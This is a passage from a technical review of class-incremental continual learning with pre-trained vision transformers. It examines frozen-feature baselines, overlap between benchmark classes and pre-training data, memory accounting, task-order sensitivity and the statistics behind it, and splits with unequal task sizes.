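Rao and colleagues also report a version that never trains the transformer. It applies a fixed random transformation to the frozen features, then models each class by its average and covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. This improves on using averages alone because the same distance from a class's average can matter more in one direction than another.

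Suppose each photograph has two features. The first varies a lot within every class (variance 4) and the second varies little (variance 0.25). The average is (0, 0) for "dog" and (2, 1) for "tiger", and a new photograph has the features (2, 0.2). By ordinary squared distance, it is 4.04 from "dog" and 0.64 from "tiger", so a plain prototype classifier answers "tiger". Dividing each squared difference by the variance gives

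dog: 2²/4 + 0.2²/0.25 = 1.16

tiger: 0²/4 + 0.8²/0.25 = 2.56

The classifier now predicts "dog". A difference of 2 in the first feature is common within a class, but a difference of 0.8 in the second is rare.

With 768 features instead of two, a covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 30 photographs of one bird species. Rao and colleagues therefore blend each class's matrix with the average matrix over all classes and add a small constant to the diagonal. In their main settings, the average has ten times the weight of the class's own matrix.

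The table compares this frozen version with the best method Rao and colleagues list for each dataset. It also includes Cars-196, a dataset of 196 car models, which they tested in the same way.

| Dataset | Frozen features | Best method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.28 | 92.00 | 93.56 |
| CUB-200 | 85.73 | 89.23 | 88.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 75.93 | 80.14 | 83.41 |
| Cars-196 | 66.71 | 82.61 | 86.79 |

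On CIFAR-100, the best of about twenty methods scores 0.7 points higher than a pre-trained network whose frozen features were never trained on CIFAR-100, and choosing the best method after seeing the scores slightly exaggerates that gain. Joint training scores only 2.3 points above the frozen features, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish good continual learners from one another any more. The gap between joint training and frozen features is 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and 20 points on Cars-196, where the best method recovers 16 of the 20. Continual learning from a pre-trained model can therefore matter a great deal when the original features don't suit the new classes.

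Careless fine-tuning can also make a pre-trained network worse. When Rao and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on each task in turn without protecting its features, and kept the same kind of classifier, they got 77.27% on CIFAR-100, 14 points lower than without fine-tuning.

### Classes the network has already seen

A pre-trained network may do well on a benchmark because it has learned generally useful features, or because it has already learned the benchmark's classes. Jiang and colleagues state that none of their six datasets is part of the pre-training data, which they say avoids data leakage. This may be true of the images, but the classes in each of the three standard datasets overlap with ImageNet in a different way.

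**CIFAR-100** shares many everyday categories with ImageNet, such as tigers, tractors and televisions. For *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), researchers removed by hand 389 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, then pre-trained a vision transformer on the other 611. Pre-training still raised final accuracy, averaged over five experiments, from 46.88% to 66.89% for the replay method DER++ and from 32.42% to 68.25% for PASS, another established method.

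The gains of 20 and 36 points show that most of the benefit doesn't depend on pre-training on the test classes. To measure how much the removed classes would have added, the same transformer would need to be pre-trained on all 1,000 classes too. Ideally, it would also be pre-trained on a third set with 389 random classes removed, because a network trained on fewer classes probably learns poorer features whichever ones are missing.

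Other teams have avoided the overlap without measuring it. *Class Incremental Learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training and Prototype Learning* (2023) removes the classes of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 from the pre-training data and uses the resulting ResNet-50 for every method it compares. *Class Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) replaces the ImageNet-21K weights of an existing method with CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, to keep the overlap from biasing the results. This removes a known overlap but may introduce an unknown one. CLIP's training data have no fixed list of classes to check, and captioned pictures from the web surely include CIFAR-100 classes such as tigers and tractors.

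CUB-200 overlaps mainly with ImageNet-21K, which contains many kinds of bird. All three of the 2026 papers in the earlier table used ImageNet-21K weights for CUB-200, though Park and colleagues used ImageNet-1K weights for the other two datasets. Plain class averages still reached 80.49% with the ImageNet-1K weights of Yi and colleagues, so the frozen network's good results on birds don't depend on the larger dataset alone.

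ImageNet-R overlaps most directly with the pre-training data, since all 200 of its classes are ImageNet classes in other styles. A transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-1K has already been trained to tell these 200 classes apart, although mostly in photographs. Results from Janson and colleagues and from Yi and colleagues suggest that this matters. Both teams tested a baseline that uses plain averages of frozen features. These averages don't depend on how the classes arrive, so the final scores are comparable despite the different numbers of tasks. On ImageNet-R, the baseline scored 55.56% with ImageNet-21K weights and 61.35% with ImageNet-1K weights. On CIFAR-100, it scored 83.70% with ImageNet-21K weights and 76.21% with ImageNet-1K weights. The two teams' code differs in other ways, including how it measures distance, so the pre-training may not explain all of this. But a difference of 6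 or 7 points in the baseline is larger than most of the improvements that new methods report.

*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) uses the same list of 389 classes to check that its gains on ImageNet-R don't come from leaked knowledge. Its team got the list from the researchers who compiled it and prepared new starting prompts without the overlapping classes. This protection is limited because the list covers classes that resemble those in CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, and may omit many ImageNet-R classes.

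Pre-training without labels offers another way to estimate the effect. Park and colleagues report ImageNet-R results in ten tasks for networks pre-trained with iBOT and DINO, two methods that learn from the ImageNet images alone:

| Method | ImageNet-1K with labels | iBOT | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | 71.32 | 61.51 | 58.57 |
| CODA-Prompt | 75.45 | 66.56 | 63.15 |
| Park and colleagues | 80.23 | 72.71 | 69.41 |

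Removing the labels from pre-training lowered these methods' scores by 7.5 to 12.8 points. Not all of that drop comes from losing prior exposure to the class names, because label-free pre-training also produced weaker features for other purposes. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, joint training averaged 88.05% over four datasets with labelled pre-training but only 82.20% with MoCoV3, another label-free method. Still, the ranking of the methods didn't change, which gives some support to comparisons within a paper.

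The usual defense of starting from pre-trained models is that people who build image classifiers do so in practice. Wang and colleagues make this argument for DualPrompt. Janson and colleagues accept that pre-trained weights are reasonable in continual learning, but they want methods to go well beyond the knowledge already in the model and benchmarks to differ enough from the pre-training data.

The reply justifies using a pre-trained model, but not testing it on classes from its pre-training data. A company adding products to a catalogue, or a hospital adding rare diseases, may well use a pre-trained transformer, but its new classes probably aren't in ImageNet. For these users, Cars-196 is likely to be a better guide than CIFAR-100, although overlap with the pre-training data isn't the only thing that affects how well a benchmark predicts results on new data.

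Zhou, Cai and colleagues propose four other benchmarks for pre-trained models: ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, OmniBenchmark and VTAB. They chose them because their images differ greatly from ImageNet's, but the classes aren't necessarily new. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of difficult photographs of ImageNet classes. It is hard, since joint training reached only 54.66% on it in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but pre-training on ImageNet already covers its classes. *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (2022) treats overlap more openly, and includes a benchmark cut from ImageNet itself to test what happens when the new data closely resemble the pre-training data.

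### Counting the memory

Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that a fair comparison must give every method the same amount of memory, counting the stored network as well as the stored images. When they did this with small networks, most of DER's lead over iCaRL disappeared. The issue is much bigger with a ViT-B/16, whose 86 million weights take up 344 MB at four bytes each, while the entire CIFAR-100 training set takes up 154 MB uncompressed. A learner with enough memory for this network could therefore keep every CIFAR-100 image, so a limit of 2,000 images makes sense there only for reasons other than memory, such as privacy.

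More memory doesn't explain why pre-trained methods beat the older ones, however. The small network from *iCaRL* and its 2,000 images occupy about 8 MB, compared with 346 MB for DualPrompt. With 346 MB, iCaRL could store the whole training set and train on all the classes jointly. The small network would then reach 68.6%, still 18 points below DualPrompt.

Memory comparisons between methods that use the same transformer only need to count what each method adds to it. SimpleCIL stores an average for each class. Each average has 768 four-byte numbers, or 3,072 bytes, the same size as one CIFAR-100 image. DualPrompt adds 1.90 MB, or about 620 CIFAR-100 images. The best replay method with 1,000 images scored 72.15%, so DualPrompt keeps a clear lead on CIFAR-100 even over a method that stores more.

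Some newer methods that store no old images use much more memory:

- A full covariance matrix has 768 × 768 entries and takes up as much space as 768 CIFAR-100 images, or half that if the learner exploits its symmetry. Each class has only 500 training images.
- MILES adds several modules for each task. One matrix in them has 768 × 768 weights, so over 50 tasks this matrix alone takes up as much space as 38,400 of the 50,000 training images.
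- The 1,024 ImageNet images that Rao and colleagues use to track changes in the features occupy 154 MB at the transformer's input size, about the same as the whole CIFAR-100 training set. They found that 256 images worked almost as well.

Storing statistics instead of images does save memory when the images are larger. At the transformer's input size of 224 × 224 pixels, an uncompressed ImageNet-R image takes up 49 times as much space as a CIFAR-100 image. A covariance matrix then takes up as much space as about 16 images, and an average ImageNet-R class has 120 training images.

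Using more memory for networks doesn't guarantee a better score. Jiang and colleagues ran DER with a complete copy of the transformer for every task, which comes to 3.4 GB of weights after ten tasks, and let it store 2,000 images. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 83.64%, about three points below APER, which trains only during the first task and stores no images.

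## What the benchmarks assume about task order

Many class-incremental papers shuffle the classes once, with seed 1993, while others report the mean over three to five random orders. Both practices assume that the untested orders would give much the same result. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) complained that researchers routinely overlook the effect of task order so that scores stay comparable. In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) added that published benchmark results rarely give the exact order.

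### Counting the orders

Two class orders count as the same if they put the same classes into the same tasks in the same sequence. The arrangement inside a task makes no difference, because the network trains on that task's images shuffled together. For N classes in K tasks of M classes each, the number of different orders is therefore

N! / (M!)^K

Six classes can be divided into three tasks of two in 720/8 = 90 orders, because there are 15 ways to pair up the classes and six ways to order each set of three pairs. With ten equal tasks, CIFAR-100 has about 2.4 × 10^92 possible orders and CUB-200 has about 10^191.

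Ten fixed tasks can be arranged in only 3.6 million sequences, so nearly all of the 10^92 orders differ in which classes share a task. The term "task order" is slightly misleading because a random seed also changes the grouping of classes into tasks.

### Six classes in every order

Nobody can train a network on all 10^92 orders, so Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, used only the first six classes of CIFAR-100 and of ImageNet-R, which left 90 orders for each. They ran a dozen methods on every order and compared the full range of final accuracies with the results from seeds 0, 42 and 1993, which many papers use. The table shows part of their results on CIFAR-100.

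| Method | Pre-trained | Lowest of 90 | Highest of 90 | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | yes | 71.83 | 92.50 | 83.83–87.33 |
| CODA-Prompt | yes | 64.67 | 87.00 | 76.83–81.83 |
| MOS | yes | 92.17 | 97.67 | 95.33–95.83 |
| EASE | yes | 95.33 | 95.83 | 95.50–95.50 |
| RanPAC | yes | 98.50 | 98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |
| iCaRL | no | 36.33 | 53.33 | 43.00–43.00 |
| DER | no | 16.83 | 45.50 | 24.17–34.17 |
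| Elastic weight consolidation | no | 12.50 | 39.00 | 26.17–27.50 |

L2P's accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the task order, but the results from the three seeds spanned only 3.5 points of that range. RanPAC's accuracy varied by a third of a point, which is equivalent to two of the 600 test images.

The three seeds also made elastic weight consolidation look safer than DER in the worst case. With those seeds, the lowest score was 26.17% for elastic weight consolidation and 24.17% for DER. Over all 90 orders, the lowest score was 12.50% for elastic weight consolidation and 16.83% for DER.

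This is a fair warning, but three draws can't be expected to find the worst of 90 orders, since the chance of including it is 3/90, or about 3%. A small standard deviation over three seeds doesn't show the full range of possible results.

Lai and colleagues describe the 90 accuracies as nearly normally distributed, which would make a mean and a standard deviation a good summary. Their normality tests don't quite support this, because they first applied a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the data to whatever power makes them look most normal. A power of 1 would leave the shape unchanged. For L2P on CIFAR-100 the best power was 11.9, which suggests the original accuracies had a long tail of low values from bad task orders.

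### Classifiers that end the same in every order

The results of some methods hardly vary with task order because their final classifier doesn't depend on it. The clearest case is a prototype classifier on frozen features, such as SimpleCIL.

Let φ be the frozen feature extractor, and let x₁, …, x_n be the training images of class k. The prototype of the class is

p_k = (1/n) Σ_i φ(x_i)

Calculating the prototype p_k requires only φ and the images of class k. Since φ never changes, p_k is the same whichever task class k arrives in and whichever classes arrive with it. The learner therefore ends with the same N prototypes in every order. It gives each test image the label of the nearest prototype, so the labels and the accuracy are the same in all 10^92 orders.

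The argument extends to better classifiers built from sums. Ridge regression fits a linear classifier Θ to the feature vectors h of the training images and their labels y (each written as a list of zeros with a 1 for the correct class):

Θ = (Σ h hᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ h yᵀ

The learner only has to keep the two sums and add each new task's images to them. The totals are the same in any task order, so Θ is too, as long as λ, the penalty on large weights, is fixed in advance. RanPAC uses a classifier of this type on randomly expanded features. Its small variation across orders presumably arises because it can also adapt the network to the first task. APER trains on the first task and then freezes the network, so it is not exactly invariant either, since the order determines which classes shape its features.

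Final average accuracy can vary with class order when tasks have test sets of different sizes. Suppose a frozen classifier gets 10 of 10 bird images right, 5 of 10 dogs, 15 of 30 tigers and 10 of 10 fish. If birds and dogs form one task and tigers and fish the other, the task accuracies are 75% and 62.5%, and their mean is 68.75%. If birds and fish share a task instead, the task accuracies are 100% and 50%, and the mean is 75%, even though the classifier's 60 predictions are the same. This can happen on ImageNet-R, whose classes have different numbers of test images, but not on CIFAR-100 split into equal tasks.

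Average incremental accuracy depends on the class order even on CIFAR-100, because the order determines which classes are tested in the early stages. SimpleCIL's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 does not depend on the order, so its standard deviation over class orders should be exactly zero. A nonzero value means the code has some other source of variation.

### Building an easy and a hard order

For methods that do depend on the order, Lai and colleagues propose to look for extreme orders deliberately. Their protocol, EDGE (Extreme case-based Distribution and Generalization Evaluation), uses only the names of the classes:

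1. Encode each class name with the text encoder of CLIP, the model trained on images paired with text, and calculate the similarity of every pair of names.
2. For the hard order, cluster similar names and keep them together in the same task as far as possible. Start with the task least similar to the others, then keep adding the task least similar to those already placed.
3. For the easy order, spread similar names over different tasks, and choose each next task to be as similar as possible to the earlier ones.
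4. Repeat this with coarser and finer clusters, and keep the hard order with the lowest score and the easy order with the highest.
5. Add one random order, train on all three, and report the mean and standard deviation.

The score in step 4 adds up the similarities between classes in consecutive tasks:

S = K / ((K − 1)N) × Σ_i Σ_{c in task i} Σ_{c′ in task i+1} sim(c, c′)

Suppose the classes are apple, pear, car and truck. The similarity is 0.9 for apple–pear and car–truck, and 0.2 for every other pair. If apples and pears form the first task and cars and trucks the second, the similarities of the four pairs across tasks add up to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Multiplying by the factor 2/(1 × 4) = 0.5 gives S = 0.4. If apples and cars come first and pears and trucks second, the similarities add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, and S = 1.1. EDGE therefore treats the first order as hard and the second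 as easy.

Lai and colleagues reason that a jump between unrelated tasks changes the weights more and so causes more forgetting. In their experiments, accuracy rose with S for most methods, but not all. One might expect the opposite because of confusion between tasks, since apples and pears never share a training set in the easy order.

Class names only partly predict what the images look like. Building the orders from image features instead of names left 77% to 83% of the classes in the same task, depending on the dataset. Medical labels worked less well. On a dataset of skin lesions, the rank correlation between name similarity and image similarity was only 0.28, though it rose to 0.65 when GPT-5 expanded each name into a short visual description.

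### From six classes to the full benchmarks

Lai and colleagues then ran EDGE on all the classes of CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and ImageNet-R, divided into equal tasks. The table shows the width of each range they report, in points, first for three random seeds and then for EDGE.

| Method | CIFAR-100: seeds | EDGE | CUB-200: seeds | EDGE | ImageNet-R: seeds | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 1.55 | 2.95 | 2.38 | 16.25 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
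| CODA-Prompt | 0.39 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 8.59 | 0.51 | 3.70 |
| Hide-Prompt | 1.14 | 3.11 | 1.08 | 4.95 | 1.40 | 2.08 |
| EASE | 0.29 | 2.64 | 1.97 | 1.77 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| MOS | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 2.47 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| RanPAC | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.68 |

The large spreads in the six-class experiment mostly don't carry over to the full benchmarks. L2P's range on CIFAR-100 shrank from 20.67 points with six classes to 2.95 with all 100. This is probably because one awkward pair of classes makes up a third of a six-class test, while lucky and unlucky combinations largely cancel out across 100 classes. EDGE doesn't search every order, so the true range must be at least somewhat wider than 2.95 points.

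CUB-200 is the exception. EDGE found a hard order in which L2P scored 59.75% and an easy one in which it scored 76.00%, although its scores over three random seeds ranged from 66.18% to 68.56%. Bird species in the same family resemble each other, so perhaps how they are grouped into tasks matters more than it does for the assorted objects of CIFAR-100.

Further runs on CUB-200 give the best evidence of how rare such extremes are. Lai and colleagues trained L2P on 600 random orders and compared them with a hard order that scored 58.5% and an easy one that scored 72.3%. Only six random orders scored below the hard one, with a minimum of 57.55%, and none scored above the easy one. For EASE, the hard and easy orders scored 84.29% and 85.37%. Of about 400 random orders, four scored below the hard one and one scored above the easy one, with scores ranging from 84.09% to 85.41%. Task order can therefore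 change L2P's score on this benchmark by about 15 points, but EASE's by little more than one point.

The range EDGE reports can also be wrong. FOSTER, a method trained from scratch, has a mean of 49.62% over the three EDGE orders on CIFAR-100, with a reported range of 49.21% to 51.23%. To give that mean, the third order must have scored about 48.4%, below the reported minimum. Presumably the third order was the random one and was harder for FOSTER than the "hard" one.

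Random shuffles may also be a poor model of how classes arrive in practice. A shop is more likely to add a range of shoes than one shoe, one lamp and one saw. Masana and colleagues made this point when they built class orders from CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses to test methods on tasks with related classes. EDGE's hard orders also keep related classes together. For a company that adds whole product ranges, L2P's 59.75% on CUB-200 could be closer to normal than its three-seed average of 67.25%.

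### How many orders an average needs

Lai and colleagues support their case against small samples with a theorem. It gives a number L of random orders that is enough for their mean accuracy to lie within ε of the mean over all |Ω| orders, with probability at least 1 − δ. When L is far smaller than |Ω|, the condition is

L ≥ ln(2|Ω|/δ) / (2ε²)

For 100 classes, a tolerance of 10 points (ε = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), they calculate that L must be about 20,000. Their approximation overestimates |Ω|, and the exact count of 2.4 × 10^92 gives an L of about 10,800. Either way, they conclude that random sampling is impractical.

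But the condition is sufficient and not necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, covers any quantity between 0 and 1:

P(|sample mean − true mean| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Lε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

L ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 184.4

So 185 orders are enough for the same tolerance and confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many orders are possible, much as an opinion poll doesn't need a bigger sample in a bigger country.

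The extra factor of |Ω| comes from the end of the proof, where Lai and colleagues make the probability of error smaller than δ/|Ω| so that they can sum it over all the orders. This technique, called a union bound, makes many statements hold at once, but the theorem is a single statement about one mean.

The full version of the theorem also mishandles sampling without repetition. It multiplies L by (|Ω| − L)/(|Ω| − 1) to account for this, but the factor makes the requirement harder to meet as the sample grows, when it should make it easier. With 90 orders, the left-hand side never exceeds 23, while the right-hand side is 409. No sample would meet the condition, even one that contained all 90 orders and so gave the exact mean.

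A second theorem is meant to show that adding one very easy and one very hard order cuts the number of orders required to around 50 if their accuracies are 10 points apart. The proof assumes that every other order scores between those two. Every order's accuracy is then within 10 points of the mean, so a single random order already meets the 10-point tolerance.

In practice, averages are much more precise than Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, because the inequality allows for accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. The standard error of the mean of L random orders is σ/√L, where σ is the standard deviation over all orders. If L2P's 600 scores on CUB-200 are roughly normal, with 1% of them below 58.5% and none above 72.3%, then σ is probably under 3 points. Three random orders would then give a standard error below about 1.7 points, which is precise enough to establish a lead of ten points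 but not a lead of half a point. Testing both methods on the same orders makes the comparison more precise if the same orders are hard for both.

The mean of a small random sample is unbiased, although Lai and colleagues say it is biased. Any one sample, such as three fixed seeds, may give a mean that is too high or too low, but the means are right on average.

Their claim about the spread is better supported, though part of the shortfall comes from their variance formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations over three runs by 3. The deviations are measured from the sample mean, which lies closer to the three scores than the true mean does, so statisticians divide by 2 to compensate. Dividing by 3 gives, on average, two-thirds of the true variance. The standard deviation of L2P's three random scores on CUB-200 (66.18%, 67.01% and 68.56%) is 0.99 if we divide by 3 and 1.21 if we divide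 by 2.

EDGE, by contrast, overstates the standard deviation. For L2P on CUB-200 it gives 6.68 points, more than twice what the 600 random orders suggest, because EDGE picks two of its three orders for being extreme. This figure helps show how far scores can move, but it shouldn't be reported after a "±" as if it described the variation across random orders.

The argument about worst cases still holds. The chance that L random orders include none of the worst 5% is 0.95^L, which is 86% for three orders and 77% for five. For a 95% chance of including at least one, a researcher would need 59 orders. EDGE gets close to the extremes with two chosen orders, which saves a lot of computing time when each run takes hours. Its advantage is smaller for estimating the whole distribution. In the six-class experiment, five or six random orders did as well as EDGE's three.

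*PatchAdaNet* (2026), on learning new classes without labels, shows how much a single class order can affect the average. In one setting, four of its five class orders scored between 20.9 and 24.4, and the fifth scored 14.2. The average over the five was 20.5. Three of those orders picked at random would have had a 40% chance of missing the low one, and their expected average would then have been about 22.

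Reporting how much results vary with task order isn't very difficult. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tasks, uses eight task orders. For each method, it gives the standard deviation across the orders and a 95% confidence interval for the mean, calculated by repeatedly resampling the eight results.

### Whether the order changes the ranking

Most readers use these benchmarks to compare methods, so changes in the scores matter less if all methods rise and fall together. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Model or 603 Exemplars* for five methods: plain replay, iCaRL, WA, DER and their own MEMO, which copies only the deepest layers of the network for each task. Their main results used seed 1993. When they repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with seeds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

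This is evidence against the idea that one seed gives arbitrary rankings, and it comes partly from the same people, since Da-Wei Zhou and Han-Jia Ye worked on both the MEMO and EDGE papers. However, it covers a favourable split, Base-50 Inc-5, whose large first task leaves less room for order to matter than equal tasks would. The published plots also show means and standard deviations over the five runs, which can hide a change in ranking in a single run.

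The results of Lai and colleagues on the full benchmarks point the same way. They tested six pre-trained methods and six trained from scratch on each of the three datasets. Ranking the methods in each group by their mean gives almost identical lists for the three random seeds and for EDGE. Only two neighbouring pairs change places, and the methods in each pair were less than 0.2 points apart with the random seeds. (The agreement is a little flattering, because EDGE's random order appears to be one of the three seeds.)

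The ranking can depend on class order when the methods are close and one of them is less stable. On CUB-200, RanPAC averaged 89.49% and MOS 89.08% over the three seeds. With EDGE, MOS ranged from 87.69% to 90.16% and RanPAC from 89.31% to 89.90%. Someone who can't choose the order in which classes arrive would probably prefer RanPAC, because its worst case is better.

### Similar or dissimilar neighbours

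The experiments described so far change both which classes share a task and the order of the tasks. Other research keeps the tasks fixed and changes only their order.

Bell and Lawrence first used artificial images of stripes, and each task was to sort them into two categories. In sequences of three tasks, swapping the last two changed average forgetting by 11 points and average accuracy by 6 points. They also checked that this wasn't noise between runs. With six tasks, retraining in the same order with a new random seed changed forgetting by only half a point on average, while a new order changed it significantly more. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports that variation due to task order ranges from 2% to 22% across methods and domains.

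Bell and Lawrence found that networks forgot less when consecutive tasks were dissimilar, though they had expected the opposite. They treated tasks as points and compared the shortest route through all of them with the longest. For real images, they measured the distance between two tasks by how sharply the loss on the first curves in the direction that learning the second would push the weights. The longest route led to less forgetting than the shortest on every dataset they tested. On CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of two classes each, the difference was 3.5 points. The longest route also beat a random order there by 2.6 points, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

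Later theoretical work supports the surprising finding that placing dissimilar tasks next to each other can help. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) finds, for linear models, that the order with the least forgetting tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other early in the sequence. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derive two rules from another linear model: neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar, and the sequence should run from the least typical task to the most typical. Both rules improved results on CIFAR-100 in a task-incremental setting.

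*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein et al., 2025) gives a geometric explanation. Suppose a model has two weights, so it is a point on a plane. The solutions to each task form a line, and all the lines cross at one point, which solves every task. Training on a task moves the model to the nearest point on that task's line. If the model is on one line at distance 1 from the crossing, and the next task's line is at an angle θ to it, training leaves the model at distance cos θ. That distance is 0.98 for a similar task, with an angle of 10°, and 0.17 for a very different task, with an angle of 80°.

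This suggests a greedy order, which always chooses the task on which the current model does worst. Tsipory and colleagues tried this on 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, training a linear classifier on features from a network that had already learned CIFAR-100, and the greedy order beat a random one. But they also constructed sets of tasks on which, if the learner sees each task only once, the greedy order leaves a large loss however many tasks there are, while the loss of a random order shrinks towards zero as tasks are added.

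These results seem to contradict EDGE, whose easy orders place similar tasks next to each other. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that some class-incremental papers favour similarity because they also change the mixture of classes inside each task. In the fruit and vehicle example, EDGE's easy order splits up the fruit so that each task contains one fruit and one vehicle. The benefit may come from this mixture, which forces the network to learn more varied features in each task, and have little to do with the sequence of tasks. Comparing the 90 six-class orders could separate the effects of mixture and sequence, since they consist of 15 groupings in six sequences each, but Lai and colleagues report the ranges only for all 90 together.

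Some methods try to be robust to task order. In *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier ones that change the network's structure. APD divides the weights into a part that all tasks share and a small part for each task, and HALRP uses compact approximations of the weight changes that each task needs. Their own method, GDDSG, groups the classes instead. It calculates each class's average feature vector with a frozen network and links two classes if their averages are closer than a threshold, which depends on how spread out the two classes are. It then sorts the classes so that no group contains two linked classes, and trains a separate classifier for each group.

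With the four example classes, GDDSG would link apple with pear and car with truck, and could form the groups {apple, car} and {pear, truck}. These match the tasks in EDGE's easy order, but the learner forms them itself, so the classes don't have to arrive that way. The groups can still depend somewhat on the order, because each new class has to fit into the existing groups. Each group's classifier is a ridge regression on frozen features, and a single such classifier for all the classes would end up the same in every order. The grouping is therefore worthwhile only if it improves accuracy.

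## What equal-sized tasks assume about difficulty

Every split discussed so far, except the Base-50 kind, gives each task the same number of classes. Researchers treat the tasks as equal in other ways too. Final average accuracy gives every task the same weight, as if all tasks were equally hard. A curve of accuracy over ten tasks spaces the tasks evenly along the axis, as if the network had learned the same amount from each.

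*Harnessing Neural Unit Dynamics for Effective and Scalable Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough check on the first idea. For each task, its method adds randomly generated neurons until the network reaches a target accuracy or has 200 new neurons, so harder tasks should need more neurons. Li, Wang and colleagues tried it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, split into five tasks of two classes each. With a target of 95%, the tasks took 20, 70, 20, 10 and 20 neurons. With a target of 99%, three of the five hit the limit of 200, while another needed 30.

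### Five trees or five unrelated objects

A CIFAR-100 task could consist of the five classes in the superclass "trees", or of maples, tigers, tractors, televisions and roses. Either task would have 2,500 training images and 500 test images, and random guessing would score 20%. But colour and outline help a lot in separating a tiger from a tractor, whereas telling a maple from an oak in a 32 × 32 pixel image requires much finer features.

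The two tasks also prepare the network differently for later classes. The network can learn the mixed task without learning what distinguishes one tree from another, so it may struggle when oaks are added later. The tree task requires it to learn those distinctions, but probably prepares it poorly for televisions.

Random shuffling almost never produces the tree task. There are about 75 million ways to choose five classes out of 100, and only 20 of them give a complete superclass. In the common split into ten tasks of ten, each task contains 45 pairs of classes. On average 1.8 of these pairs come from the same superclass, with a standard deviation of 1.2, while a task made of two whole superclasses would have 20. By this measure, random tasks on CIFAR-100 are fairly alike, and treating them as equally hard is a reasonable approximation. (Superclasses are only a rough guide to similarity,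 since one of them puts bicycles together with trains.)

Shuffling the classes evens out task difficulty by putting most similar classes in different tasks. CIFAR-100 has 200 pairs of classes that share a superclass. Ten random tasks contain only about 18 of these pairs, so the network has to tell the rest apart in the final test without having trained on both classes together. High learning accuracy on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to make fine distinctions.

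Shuffling the classes of CUB-200 can't produce an easy mixture because they are all birds, but some species resemble one another more than others. The dataset has more than 20 sparrows and more than 20 warblers, as well as pelicans, which are hard to mistake for either. A random task of ten species contains about one sparrow on average, so the sparrows are spread over many tasks, and the model usually doesn't have to tell two of them apart until the test.

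On CUB-200, the number of tasks matters a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. *One Adapter for All* (Zhang and He, 2026) splits the dataset into 5, 10, 20 and 40 equal tasks. CL-LoRA, which trains small extra modules on each task, fell from 84.45% with five tasks to 58.64% with 40. APER, which trains only on the first task, stayed between 86.89% and 87.67%.

### Splits with unequal tasks

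One direct test of the assumption is to keep the dataset and change the task sizes, as Li and colleagues did on CIFAR-100. They used tasks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes, and then tasks of 2, 4, 6 classes and so on. Ten tasks in the second pattern would need 110 classes, and CIFAR-100 has only 100, so at least one task must have been smaller. Almost all the methods they compared did worse than on equal splits, though they plot these results without giving exact figures.

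This result is hard to interpret. The equal splits had 10 and 25 tasks, so none matches the four-task sequence in length. Later tasks are also mostly larger, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a task's size and its position.

The scoring may also account for part of the drop, because Li and colleagues average accuracy over tasks rather than images. Suppose a network finishes with accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% on tasks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes. The mean over tasks is 57.5%, but the network classifies 64% of the test images correctly. In the mean over tasks, a class in the first task counts four times as much as a class in the last, and the first task is usually the one the network has forgotten most.

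Zhang and He controlled more of these factors. Their motivating example is a clothing shop that adds many categories at the start of a season and only a few on an ordinary day. In their splits, the number of classes shrinks exponentially from the largest task to the smallest. With 100 classes in ten tasks, the largest task has more than 35 classes and the smallest have one to three. Sizes of 40, 24, 14, 9, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 would fit. They then shuffle the tasks and average the results over five runs with different class and task orders. Every method starts from the same pre-trained ViT-B/16 and stores no old images.

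The paper that introduces One-A reports final accuracy on CUB-200 in 20 tasks, with equal tasks, unequal tasks in random order, and unequal tasks from largest to smallest. One-A merges the modules trained on each task into a single one. ACMap also merges modules, but by simple averaging.

| Method | Equal | Unequal, random order | Unequal, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 57.28 | 53.04 | 53.47 |
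| DualPrompt | 65.09 | 53.76 | 55.19 |
| CODA-Prompt | 70.96 | 66.02 | 64.83 |
| SEMA | 74.32 | 71.83 | 67.88 |
| CL-LoRA | 66.54 | 65.48 | 49.22 |
| EASE | 87.11 | 83.12 | 84.31 |
| ACMap | 86.92 | 87.34 | 86.57 |
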